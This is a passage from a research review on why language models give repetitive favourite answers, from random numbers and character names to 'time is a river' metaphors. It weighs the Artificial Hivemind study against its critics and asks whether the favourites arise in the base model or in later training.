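| 1–5 | 3 (30 of 33) | 3 (13 of 16) |
| 1–10 | 7 (28 of 33) | 7 (11 of 16) |
| 1–20 | 14 (12 of 33) | 15 (5 of 16) |
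| 1–30 | 17 (14 of 33) | 17 (6 of 16) |
| 1–100 | 42 (13 of 33) | 50 (4 of 16) |

Tuned models largely agree with each other when picking a number up to 10, but much less when the range is larger, although each model remains highly repetitive. With numbers up to 30, the tuned Qwen3 1.7B gives 15 about as reliably as Gemma gives 17. Its base model favoured 17, with a probability of 18%, and tuning reduced that to almost zero. Across the pairs of base and tuned models, tuning made 17 more likely in ten and less likely in five.

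The models are more alike in which numbers they avoid. Base models give a range's lowest and highest numbers 30% to 60% as often as an average number in between, while tuned models almost never give them. Tuned models also avoid multiples of ten, and up to 100 they almost never choose them. Base models don't avoid multiples of ten.

Avoiding round numbers automatically raises the share of odd ones, so Ansari removed multiples of five, the two endpoints and each model's favourite number before comparing odd with even. In the range up to 100, the median tuned model still gave odd numbers about twice the probability of even ones. In the smaller ranges, about a third of the tuned models favoured even numbers.

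People have similar habits, though the evidence covers only small ranges. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, whose work Ansari cites, asked passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. Across this study and three earlier ones, 28% of 1,770 people said 7. Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people want an answer that looks spontaneous, which rules out endpoints, the midpoint, even numbers and multiples of three. Tuned models also avoid endpoints and somewhat prefer odd numbers, but they hardly avoid midpoints. They also avoid round numbers, which Kubovy and Psotka's explanation doesn't cover.

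Ansari's models have at most 8 billion parameters and were tested with essentially one request, so the exact favourites may not carry over to larger assistants. The base models also needed a different format, with two worked examples before the question, and a base model's distribution depends heavily on the prompt. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) tried 100 lead-ins, from "drum roll... your lucky number is:" to "According to my calculations, the number is", on each of 15 random-choice tasks. When a base model had to give a random digit, one lead-in produced a peak at 7 and another produced a strong preference for 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the distributions were nearly the same whatever the lead-in. Ansari's near-even base distributions may therefore be peculiar to one prompt, but a more playful request is unlikely to make a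 tuned model much less predictable.

### The same names in different stories

A character's name is also a single pick, made in the middle of a longer text. In Hamilton and Mimno's 20,000 stories, the most common names after Elias were Mara, which appeared in 16.7% of them, and Elara, in 13.1%. The characters' jobs repeat as well. "Keeper" appears in 48% of the stories, and clockmakers, bakers and librarians are also common. At least one of eleven such words, including "lighthouse", appears in 88% of the stories.

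Hamilton and Mimno also counted these words in 272,600 stories people wrote for a Reddit forum. Only 50 mention an Elias and three mention an Elara. Based on their counts, at most 1.4% of the stories contain any of the eleven words. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the forum's writers were responding to many different prompts, while the models were only told to write a story.

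Models still reuse a few favourite names when the request is more specific. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, asked models for stories in English, Spanish, French or German that included five pictograms, given as pictures or as words, in a fixed order. On average, a model gave its most common name to 21% of its named characters and its five most common names to 46%. Two characters drawn at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time, about as often as if the model chose evenly among 14 names.

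Real names are far less concentrated than the characters' names. "Leo" was the most common name both in the French stories and among French babies born in 2020, but it accounted for 16.6% of the characters and 0.7% of the babies. In English, the characters' most common names were Elara, Tiber, Leo, Elias and Maya. Tiber is on that list only because of Gemma, which appears three times among the study's 20 "models". Those 20 are variants of about ten models, with and without features such as image input or reasoning.

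Individual models tend to use the same names from one study to the next. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used the name Elias most often in both studies, despite the different prompts. GPT-5.4 Mini used Mara most often in Hamilton and Mimno's stories. In the pictogram stories, the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano used Mira most often, followed by Mara. Llama 3.3 70B is a rare exception, since only 12% of its stories give anyone a proper name.

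### Favourites

Asking for a favourite rather than an example can change the answer. In the census, "Name a color" produced "blue" about 80% of the time, but a commenter on *Favorite colors of some LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the models' stated favourites as roughly green and purple. Another commenter cites admittedly dubious surveys in which about 30% of people chose blue. This is weak evidence, but a larger informal experiment with animals points the same way. In *AI loves octopuses*, also on LessWrong, models named octopuses surprisingly often, although octopuses seldom appear on people's lists of favourite animals. The dominant answer changed with the adjective. Asked for the "best" animal, models chose dogs 78% of the time, and for the "most likeable", 94%. For the "greatest", they chose whales more than 40% of the time.

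Films have received a more systematic test. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, had eight models choose between pairs of films, 20,000 times per model. The 200 films included 80 that critics admire but that had not been great box-office successes, and 80 for which the reverse was true. Jee and Shaw converted the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each film a strength π such that

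P(film i beats film j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

All eight models preferred the critics' films to the box-office hits, choosing them in between 66% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 88% (GPT-5.4) of the contests between the two groups. Within each company's pair of models, the larger one had the stronger preference. *Spirited Away* and *The Godfather*, which both critics and audiences had liked, ranked highest overall, followed by *Portrait of a Lady on Fire*, *Pather Panchali* and *Yojimbo*. *The Angry Birds Movie* and *Cars 2* ranked near the bottom.

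The critics' films also have higher ratings from ordinary viewers, but this explains only part of the models' preference for them. The gap between the two groups fell from 0.97 to 0.70 standard deviations when Jee and Shaw adjusted for each film's era, audience rating and number of ratings, a rough measure of how much people discuss it. The box-office hits had about twelve times as many ratings, so models that merely repeated whatever is discussed most should have favoured the hits.

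A model's stated favourite may differ from what it would recommend to a user. When Jee and Shaw asked for a recommendation for a general audience, the resulting ranking correlated only weakly with the ranking by preference (about 0.3), while three different ways of asking for a preference gave rankings that correlated at about 0.85 with one another. The experiment also supplied both films in every comparison, so it cannot show which titles a model would name unprompted.

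Models show similar preferences even when forced to choose between options with little to distinguish them. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of numbers below 1,000, and the models chose the larger number 70% to 79% of the time. With pairs of first names, the models tended to favour those more common among babies born in 2020 and avoid those more common in 1960. But Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever name came first 82% of the time, so a parent who asked it to choose between two names could reverse the answer by swapping them. Blumer and colleagues presented every pair in both orders to separate the effect of order from a preference for one of the names.

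### Lists

Blumer and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for a single list of 200 fictional cities and had to remove only one duplicate. But models often grouped similar names together in such lists, for instance giving several cities named after seasons and then several named after points of the compass, so a list of 200 names may contain far fewer separate ideas.

The order of the list also affected later choices. When Blumer and colleagues had models choose between pairs of these cities, the two Gemini models tended to favour themes that came later in the list. Within a theme, Gemini 3 Flash tended to favour the earlier names. If someone has a model brainstorm and then pick the best idea, the choice may therefore depend partly on the order of the ideas.

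Lists are harder to compare than single words. For AlgorithmWatch's *Are all LLMs the same?*, a journalist asked three chatbots for lists of 200 dates in world history. Two lists can describe the same event in different words, so exact matching would miss some repetition. Some overlap is also desirable. Emily Wenger, a Duke University professor who studies how similar models are, told the journalist that people expect models to resemble each other in some respects, such as keeping to the facts. Even if two lists had few events in common, both could concentrate on the same part of the world.

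## Do different models write the same longer answers?

Two models that both answer "oak" agree, but two essays or poems almost never match word for word. To compare longer answers, researchers have to decide what counts as similar, and the best-known result depends heavily on that decision. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reported that many different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer and colleagues then re-examined the evidence, partly with the original data, and concluded that it doesn't establish this. Other researchers have since compared models' answers with people's.

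### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang and colleagues took real user requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. They kept 37,426 harmless English messages of 15 to 200 characters that users had sent to GPT-4 models. GPT-4o then separated requests with many good answers from those with only one, and corrected unclear wording. The 26,070 open-ended requests form a dataset called Infinity-Chat.

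GPT-4o also sorted the requests into 17 types under six headings. A request can belong to several types, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The table shows the most common type under each heading.

| Heading | Most common type | Share of requests | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative content | (only one type) | 58.0% | "Generate a joke about electric vehicles." |
| Alternative styles | Writing genres | 38.5% | Tweets in the style of a named writer |
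| Information-seeking | Explanations of concepts | 23.6% | The benefits of hardwood flooring |
| Open-ended questions | Analysis and interpretation | 22.6% | The future of work in an automated economy |
| Brainstorming | (only one type) | 15.2% | A smartwatch feature for senior citizens |
| Alternative perspectives | Controversial questions | 2.5% | Whether free speech involves a paradox |

To check the sorting, Jiang and colleagues showed 100 of the requests to 86 people, with three people rating each request. For 89 of the requests, at least two of the three raters judged the request open-ended. People disagreed about how open-ended the requests were, sometimes over the same request. In 35% of the ratings, the person thought more than 20 different answers would be reasonable, and in 19%, fewer than three.

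In the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues had more than 70 models answer each of 100 requests 50 times at a temperature of 1, then measured the embedding similarity of the answers. The main text covers 25 of these models. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. For pairs of different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

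Rewording the request made little difference. In a separate test with 30 requests and 42 models, average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to different wordings of the same request. Answers were only slightly more varied when the request allowed more reasonable answers. Similarity averaged 0.800 for requests that at least one person thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.837 for the others.

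The best-known example is the request "Write a metaphor involving time." Jiang and colleagues plotted 50 answers from each of 25 models as points on a plane, with similar answers close together. They described two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

For each request, Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers from the 25 models, selected the 50 most similar, and counted how many models those came from. The average was about eight, whereas all 50 could have come from a single model if each model had its own distinct way of answering. Developers sometimes train a new model on the output of several others to increase variety, but Jiang and colleagues warn that the gain may be smaller than developers expect.

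### One dominant metaphor

Schaeffer and colleagues used two sets of answers in their re-examination. The first, which Jiang and colleagues shared privately, came from 43 models with openly available weights, not the 25 models in the plot. For the second, Schaeffer and colleagues collected 50 metaphors about each of 12 topics from 15 mostly newer models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

They first tested whether the answers form two clusters. A flat plot shows only two of an embedding's many dimensions, and in the new data those two captured 25% to 41% of the variation. Three methods that search for clusters in more dimensions found between 4 and 52 per topic. The number of clusters is weak evidence about ideas because it depends on the method and its settings. On the original data, some deliberately coarse settings produced exactly two clusters.

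Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test, without embeddings, by having Claude Fable 5 read each answer and list everything it compared time to. As a check, a second reader, also a language model, saw only the text of 200 answers and agreed on whether the answer contained a river in 198 of them.

| Time compared to | 15 newer models, all answers | 15 newer models, answers with one metaphor | 43 models from the original study |
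|---|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% | 1.3% |

(Some answers in the first and last columns contain several metaphors and count once for each.)

The answers therefore have one dominant image and many rare ones, including glaciers, candles and calligraphers. Jiang and colleagues' description understated how concentrated the answers were. Among the newer models' answers with a single metaphor, the effective number of images is 1.86, below the 2 that two equally common images would give.

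Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated, but object to the description because it affects the remedy. If models could produce only two metaphors, getting a third would require retraining. Other metaphors already appear in response to the plain request, so a different prompt might bring them out more often. How many of these other metaphors a user would see depends on the model. They come largely from five of the 15 models, which often reply with a list of several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 images appear only in such lists.

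Time is also an unusually repetitive topic. Answers about time from the same model had an average similarity of 0.854, the highest of the 12 topics. Claude Fable 5 also sorted 100 answers per topic by their main idea, and time ranked second for the share of answers with the most common idea. That share was 72% for change, 68% for time and 63% for the internet, but only 41% for love, 24% for food and 23% for nature. These answers come from 15 models, so even the lower figures mean that different companies' models often give answers with the same main idea. The share varies too much between topics for any single example to represent them all.

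### Different ideas can have similar embeddings

The broader claim rests on the similarity scores for all 100 requests. Jiang and colleagues used answers to different requests as their baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter baseline of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

Schaeffer and colleagues identified pairs of answers with different ideas in the original data in two ways. For 50 requests, software grouped the answers by their embeddings, and the researchers paired answers from different groups. For 15 requests, Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each request and assigned every answer one main idea. The share of different-idea pairs that scored above 0.8 was 32% with the first method and 20% with the second. The second result deserves more weight because the first method is partly circular, using the same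 kind of measurement to group the answers and score the pairs.

Embedding similarity is a poor guide to whether two answers share an idea. When one pair of answers shares an idea and another pair does not, the first pair has the higher similarity only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Some of the original effect remains. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. This figure comes from a run with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, and the rates under ordinary sampling were at least as high.

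However, the 61.2% covers pairs of answers from the same model, while the different-idea pairs come from the pooled answers of 43 models, so most of them compare answers from two different models. A model's own habits of length and phrasing could therefore account for part of the difference between the two rates. The surviving effect is thus better evidence that models repeat themselves than that they resemble each other. Jiang and colleagues' averages of 0.71 to 0.82 do measure similarity between models, but the lowest of these are about the same as the median for pairs with different ideas (0.70 to 0.72).

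The count of eight models among the 50 most similar answers also lacks a baseline. If models were impossible to tell apart, the 50 answers would resemble a random draw from the 1,250. Each model would then be absent with a probability of about 0.125, and the expected number of models would be

25 × [1 − C(1200, 50) / C(1250, 50)] ≈ 21.9

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Eight lies between this and the value of 1 for completely distinct models, and is nearer to 1. Schaeffer and colleagues offer 21.9 only as a rough guide, because the most similar answers are not a random draw. Nobody knows what count 25 different human writers would produce.

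Jiang and colleagues' response so far appears to be a revised version of their paper, dated 6 October 2026. The revision softens some wording that Schaeffer and colleagues criticized but keeps the main results. In its limitations section, Jiang and colleagues concede that embedding similarity may miss some creative variation and that the contrast between rivers and weavers may be too simple.

### Are people's answers more varied?

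People might very often compare time to a river too, since the metaphor goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers to three prompts from crowd workers to check, but they suspected that language models had written most of the answers, so they did not use them as a baseline.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, used existing human answers from OpenAssistant, a collection of chat messages by volunteers from around the world. They chose 390 prompts in 13 languages, each with replies from at least three people, and had 23 models answer each prompt 50 times. They used the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues.

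| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Answers from two models were more alike than answers from two people in 12 of the 13 languages and for 245 of the 253 pairs of models. The other eight pairs all include one of two very small models, whose answers outside English were often incoherent.

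These figures support both sides of the dispute. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, and the human figure is about 85% of the way from there to the figure for two models. Answering the same prompt therefore accounts for most of the similarity between models, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected, though the 85% is a rough estimate because the 0.11 comes from other prompts and models. The remaining gap of 0.093 between models and people is much smaller than Jiang and colleagues' baseline suggests, but it is too consistent across prompts to be chance.

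The gap may partly reflect the length of the answers. The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the people's 585, and longer answers may have more similar embeddings. When Davey and colleagues cut all answers to 500 characters, a single model's answers were still more alike than people's by almost the same margin. But they did not repeat the check for pairs of different models, which is the fairer comparison with pairs of people. They also tested only open-weight models. If some of the volunteers pasted in text from a chatbot, people's answers would look more alike than they really are, and the study would understate the gap.

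### Another model or another try?

In their abstract, Jiang and colleagues put more emphasis on similarity between models than on repetition within one. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of AI legal judgements, takes this to mean that the similarity between models is the stronger effect. But two models cannot agree more than the more repetitive one agrees with itself, and this limit holds for average embedding similarity as well as for exact matches. If μ_A is the average of model A's embedding vectors, each of length 1, two independent answers by A have an expected similarity of |μ_A|², and an answer by A and one by B have

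μ_A · μ_B ≤ |μ_A| |μ_B| ≤ max(|μ_A|², |μ_B|²)

For each of the 390 prompts in Davey and colleagues' data, answers from the same model were on average more alike than answers from different models. Asking another model is usually a better way to get a different answer than asking the same one again, though the second model's answer will resemble the first more than a person's would.

Qiu and colleagues also used 25 measures of content and form to compare models released between 2024 and 2026. Later models gave answers that were more similar to their own other answers but no more similar to those of other models, so the difference between the two kinds of similarity grew. Current models still differ in how they structure their answers and address the user.

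### Creativity tests and story plots

Standard creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for an everyday object or words that are as unrelated as possible, are designed to produce varied answers. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave such tests to people and to many models and compared the variety within each group. The models' answers resembled each other much more than the people's did. The difference remained after Wenger and Kenett accounted for the structure of the answers, so shared formatting is an unlikely explanation.

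A model can still do well on such a test, because the usual method scores each participant separately. If every model suggests the same clever use for a brick, each gets credit for an original idea.

Two stories can share a plot without sharing sentences, so Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, measured how predictable each part of a plot is. They gave a model the beginning of a story, had it write several continuations, and counted how often the original story's next development also appeared in them, which they call an echo. A part of the plot that rarely recurs gets a high "Sui Generis" ("of its own kind") score.

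Xu and colleagues compared stories by GPT-4 and Llama 3 with human stories from two collections, one of responses to writing prompts and one of Wikipedia plot summaries. The human stories scored significantly higher in both. Continuations of a model's story echoed what came next more often when they had more of the story to build on. In human stories, this happened only occasionally, near the beginning. Changing the instructions for the models' stories barely changed their scores.

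The scores also often dropped immediately after a peak in the models' stories, whereas they often stayed high in human stories. An unusual turn in a model's story therefore often soon led back to a predictable plot.

This method compares every story with what a model would have written. It shows that models reuse plot elements and rarely produce those that people invent. It does not measure how much people's stories differ from each other, so human writers could all favour similar plots that models do not predict. A fuller comparison would also have people continue the same openings.

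### Do reward models recognise equally good answers?

Similar answers would matter less if the systems that grade models gave equal credit to good alternatives. To test whether they do, Jiang and colleagues collected human judgements of answers to 50 requests. For each request, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of answers. The resulting 31,250 judgements showed that people often disagreed about which answer was better.

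Jiang and colleagues compared the average human judgements with three kinds of automatic score. Six reward models and four AI judges, which are language models instructed to grade answers, scored the answers directly. For another 56 language models, the score measured how predictable the answer was to the model. The automatic scores followed human judgements less closely when people rated the answers about equally or disagreed strongly about them.

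Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models fail to identify when several answers are equally good. Developers use reward models' scores in preference training, so the trained model could come to favour one answer even when people like others just as much.

Part of the weaker correlation is a statistical effect, however. Suppose that an automatic score equals the average human rating plus a random error. The correlation between the two is then

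r = σ_H / √(σ_H² + σ_E²)

where σ_H is the spread of the human averages and σ_E the spread of the errors. If both are 1, the correlation is 0.71. Selecting answers with similar human ratings reduces σ_H, and if it falls to 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.45 even though the scorer is exactly as accurate as before.

Selecting answers that people disagree about can have the same effect. An answer whose ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5 has an average of 3, so disputed answers tend to have similar averages near the middle of the scale. The lower correlations therefore don't show that reward models make larger errors on these answers. A more direct test would measure the gap between a reward model's scores for two answers that people rate equally, and check whether the more common answer consistently scores higher.

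## Are the favourite answers already in the base model?

Post-training may create a model's favourite answers, or it may only reveal favourites the base model already has. A reward model that scores the more common of two good answers higher could turn a mild preference into a fixed one. But the model may also have learned to favour oaks and rivers from its original training text, before anyone rated its answers. If post-training creates the favourites, developers can vary their instruction data or change their rewards to counter them, but those changes may do little if the favourites come from the base model.

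The two accounts are hard to separate because a base model gives almost every answer some probability. Telling them apart requires checking whether the base model already ranks the eventual favourite above other answers.

### A favourite that later training created

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for playful style, which it had used to train the optional "Nerdy" personality. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the mentions of "goblin". In 76% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit spread to answers without the personality, and OpenAI later found many mentions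 of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5.

Ordinary vocabulary provides similar but weaker evidence. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists words that Meta's Llama Instruct uses more than its base model does, and reports that people preferred texts containing many of them. But Llama Instruct was also trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human feedback.

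Both cases concern habits of style found in answers on any subject. The base model seems to matter more for the answer to a particular question.

### Fine-tuning a model to write metaphors

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) provides the most direct test. It first compares successive versions of four models from the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families on the 100 requests from the Artificial Hivemind study. After SFT alone, a model's answers to the same request already had an average embedding similarity of 0.71 to 0.81, and later stages raised this to 0.81–0.84. Much of the repetition therefore appears before preference training, but this comparison left out the base models, which need different prompts.

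To test what SFT contributes, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general instruction-and-answer examples and 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the metaphors used the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the images that models tend to use for them.

The fine-tuned model still had clear favourites for most topics. When the researchers updated all the model's weights, it compared time to a river in 57% of its answers and nostalgia to a photograph in 79%. Its favourite image for doubt, a shadow, appeared in only 20%. The fine-tuning examples taught the format but not these images, so the favourites almost certainly came from the base model.

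The researchers then added one metaphor for each test topic to the training data, in four separate runs that updated only a small set of added weights. When the new example used the topic's existing favourite image, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image reached only 1% to 12%. In the last run, the examples compared the topics to food, such as time to a sandwich and doubt to a piece of old sushi. None of the food images became common, and 48% of answers about time still compared it to a river.

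Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT data can amplify a favourite answer but cannot introduce one. Their next experiment suggests a weaker conclusion, because the model learned to call time a sandwich once the training data contained five to seven copies of the example. It is still striking that fewer copies were not enough, since the model saw each copy about 14 times during training. But five copies are only about 0.5% of this small training set, and a developer's data could easily repeat an idea that often.

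In the version that updated all the weights, training on the food metaphors made the favourite image less common for all five topics, even though the model learned no food images. For nostalgia, the use of photographs fell from 79% to 32%. The conclusion leaves out this effect.

### Making a base model answer like an assistant

If the favourites are already in the base model, a suitable prompt should bring them out without fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt on three base models. The simplest introduced a metaphor about the topic and left the model to complete it. The second listed three familiar metaphors first, such as life as a journey. The third put "Sure! Happy to help." before the simplest prompt, as an assistant might.

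With the plain prompt, the images for time ranged from a rubber band to a worm. The assistant-style opening produced the most similar answers in all three models. The table shows each base model's most common image after that opening, along with the favourite image of the Llama model that the researchers fine-tuned on the format.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B base | OLMo 3 7B base | Qwen3 8B base | Llama after format training |
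|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) | river |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) | photograph |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) | shadow |
| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) | map |
| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) | compass |

So a base model can be as repetitive as an assistant. But for three of the five topics, Llama's favourite image changed after fine-tuning, so the base model's answers to one prompt do not reliably predict which image the fine-tuned model will produce most often.

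The examples in the prompt also affect which answers the base model favours. After three well-known metaphors, Llama called time a river in 82% of answers and a thief in 17%. After three less conventional ones, the river's share fell to 27%, and 71% of answers used other images, 26 different ones in all. Examples about nature moved the answers towards mist, seeds and fog. The base model has several sets of preferences, and the preceding text determines which one appears.

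Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found a similar effect in ordinary replies. They measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step:

B = exp(H / N)

where H is the entropy of the whole reply, in natural units, and N is its length in tokens. Two equally likely choices at every step would give a B of 2. Post-trained models typically had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models. Yang and colleagues then let a 70-billion-parameter base model write replies, but had a small post-trained model supply a word whenever the base model was unsure. Most of these words came near the start, and the branching factor soon fell. Because a post-trained model chose the words, they may have carried some of its preferences as well as its style. Fortier and colleagues' fixed opening is a cleaner test.

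Neither experiment shows that the preferences came from human writing, because developers increasingly train base models on assistant-style text. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the 100-billion-token stage that followed the model's main pretraining included about 6% instruction data and 8% worked reasoning, much of it written by other models. OLMo's base model could therefore have picked up a favourite that began in the post-training of another company's assistant. Fortier and colleagues suspect something similar happened with Qwen3, which needed less prompting to converge.

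### One-word answers at each stage of training

The one-word census is a broader test than five metaphors. Parikh gave its 96 requests to successive versions of three models, 20 times each, and compared their answers with those of the 105 models in the census. The table shows how often each version gave the census's most common answer.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
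|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

SFT made the largest difference in every case. Part of that difference comes from the models learning to answer at all, so Parikh also looked at their probabilities directly. For each category, Parikh took about six of the most common answers in the census and checked which one had the highest probability under each model.

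The base models ranked the census's top answer first among six answers in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% for a random choice. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, this figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but SFT raised the top answer's share of the six answers' combined probability from 44% to 58%. In this model, SFT mostly strengthened preferences that the base model already had.

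But a model that had learned only which trees are typical would also beat random choice. The test also includes only answers that assistants already favour, so the base model might favour something outside the six.

By contrast, the OLMo 3.1 32B base model never gave "serendipity", the census's most common reply to "Pick a word", in 199 valid answers. After SFT it was the model's most common answer, at 14%, but its share fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. Parikh found the word in only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples. In some of these, a simulated tool returns random words, most often "serendipity", which appears 21 times.

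SFT seems to have introduced this favourite, but the evidence is weak. Zero in 199 is compatible with a true rate of about 1%, and an assistant-style opening might have brought the word out sooner. The finished OLMo model also says "serendipity" far less often than the models in the census, which gave it 46% of the time.

### Which of the base model's preferences wins?

In their study of random choices, Samanta and colleagues propose that if a base model can produce many different distributions of answers, SFT may work by settling on one of them. They compare the base model, whose answers vary from prompt to prompt, to a liquid that SFT crystallizes around a seed. Preference training and reinforcement learning then concentrate probability further on answers that were already common.

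For each of their 15 tasks, such as rolling a die or naming a prime number below 50, the researchers collected 2,000 valid answers per lead-in from every version of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3. The "seed" is the base-model distribution closest, on average, to the fine-tuned model's distributions. They then calculated a ratio:

r = (largest distance from the seed to a fine-tuned distribution) / (largest distance from the seed to a base distribution)

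Distance here is the average squared difference between the probabilities of each answer. The ratio fell sharply after SFT. In later stages, the models moved slightly away from the seed's exact distribution but put more probability on its most common answers. By the end, these answers were about 1.4 times as likely as in the base model for OLMo 2, and 1.3 times as likely for Tülu 3.

The analogy describes the change well, but the ratio is a lenient test of where the final distribution came from. The researchers chose the seed because it resembled the fine-tuned model, and with 100 candidates and only six or ten possible answers, at least one candidate is likely to be fairly close. A seed from one family's base model also matched the other family after SFT, but they again chose it by looking at the fine-tuned model. The method worked less well with larger sets of answers. For numbers up to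 500, probability did not concentrate on the seed's common answers, and for colour names and one-word metaphors about time, none of the 100 lead-ins produced a suitable seed. Predicting the seed before SFT would be a much stronger test, which Samanta and colleagues leave to future work.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on known data, so they could say more about where the options came from. The data contained solutions to mathematics problems in several recognisable formats, including ordinary prose and two styles of code. Reinforcement learning then made the models use one format almost exclusively, often within a single pass through the problems.

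The formats came from pretraining, but a model did not always settle on the one it had used most or the one that solved the most problems. One model began with 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in another, yet ended up using the second. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining, the model ended up using the first, although it started with a similar mix and solved more problems with the second. Model size also mattered. A model with 150 million parameters settled on code, while one with a billion parameters and the same training data moved towards prose.

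Assistants that share a base model can also have different favourite answers. DeepSeek v3-0324 and v3.2 descend from the same base without a new pretraining run, yet Parikh found that their most common answers differ in 40 of the 96 categories. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each model answered only eight times per category and v3.2's answers vary a good deal.

### Do models simply prefer common words?

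Base models' preferences don't seem to come simply from having seen some words more often than others. Parikh looked up every answer in the census in a database of word frequencies, and the models' favourite was the most common word in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is about three times as common as "carrot", yet it made up just 4 of the 828 answers models gave when asked for a vegetable. "Serendipity" ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked.

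Word frequency has some influence, since within a category models tended to answer with common words more often than rare ones (the average rank correlation was 0.30). But the favourites received an average of 63% of answers, compared with the 12% they would receive if models chose among the census's answers in proportion to word frequency.

How often models use a word in stories doesn't match how often it appears in their training data either. Hamilton and Mimno searched OLMo 3's training data for the names, jobs and places that recur in models' stories. "Elias" appeared 4 times per million words in the fiction used for pretraining, 53 times in the stories used for post-training, and 2,428 times in the stories that the four models wrote. Fewer than 4% of the post-training stories contained any of the 11 most typical words, though the share rose from 3% of the stories used for SFT to 8% of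 the preferred stories used for DPO and 11% of those used for reinforcement learning.

Hamilton and Mimno suggest, but have not tested, that post-training may make some stories more common by teaching the model to avoid others. Many of the stories in the data feature copyrighted characters or adult content, and a model that learns to avoid both might fall back on a harmless story about a lighthouse keeper. A rare story could then become a favourite even if post-training never specifically rewarded it.

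Both studies count words, but a language model learns which words follow others. "Potato" may be common because it appears in recipes, yet seldom be given as an example of a vegetable. A better test would count how often an answer follows a similar question in the training text. Fortier and colleagues mention a preliminary analysis in which frequency alone also failed to predict the favourites, but they did not examine the pretraining data in detail.

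### How far do these experiments reach?

The evidence that base models have favourite answers is stronger than the evidence about how they acquired them. No one has yet explained why one base model favours "river" over "thief" while another does the reverse, or why fine-tuning on a format changes the favourite from "time machine" to "photograph".

The fine-tuning experiments also cover only one 8-billion-parameter model and five topics. Metaphors may fit the idea of hidden preferences unusually well, because the language already has stock images for time and doubt. Time is also the most repetitive of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues studied. Answers to questions without a stock answer, such as "Pick a word", may depend more on post-training. Companies fine-tune on far more data than the roughly 1,000 examples Fortier and colleagues used, so they have many more chances to introduce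 a favourite.

Size may change the result as well. "Serendipity" appeared after SFT in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but never in 50 tries at any training stage of the two smaller models. Parikh proposes fine-tuning the same base model with and without the examples that contain the word. If "serendipity" became a favourite only with those examples, this would show that a few hundred examples among two million can create a favourite answer.

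## Which stage of later training removes the most variety?

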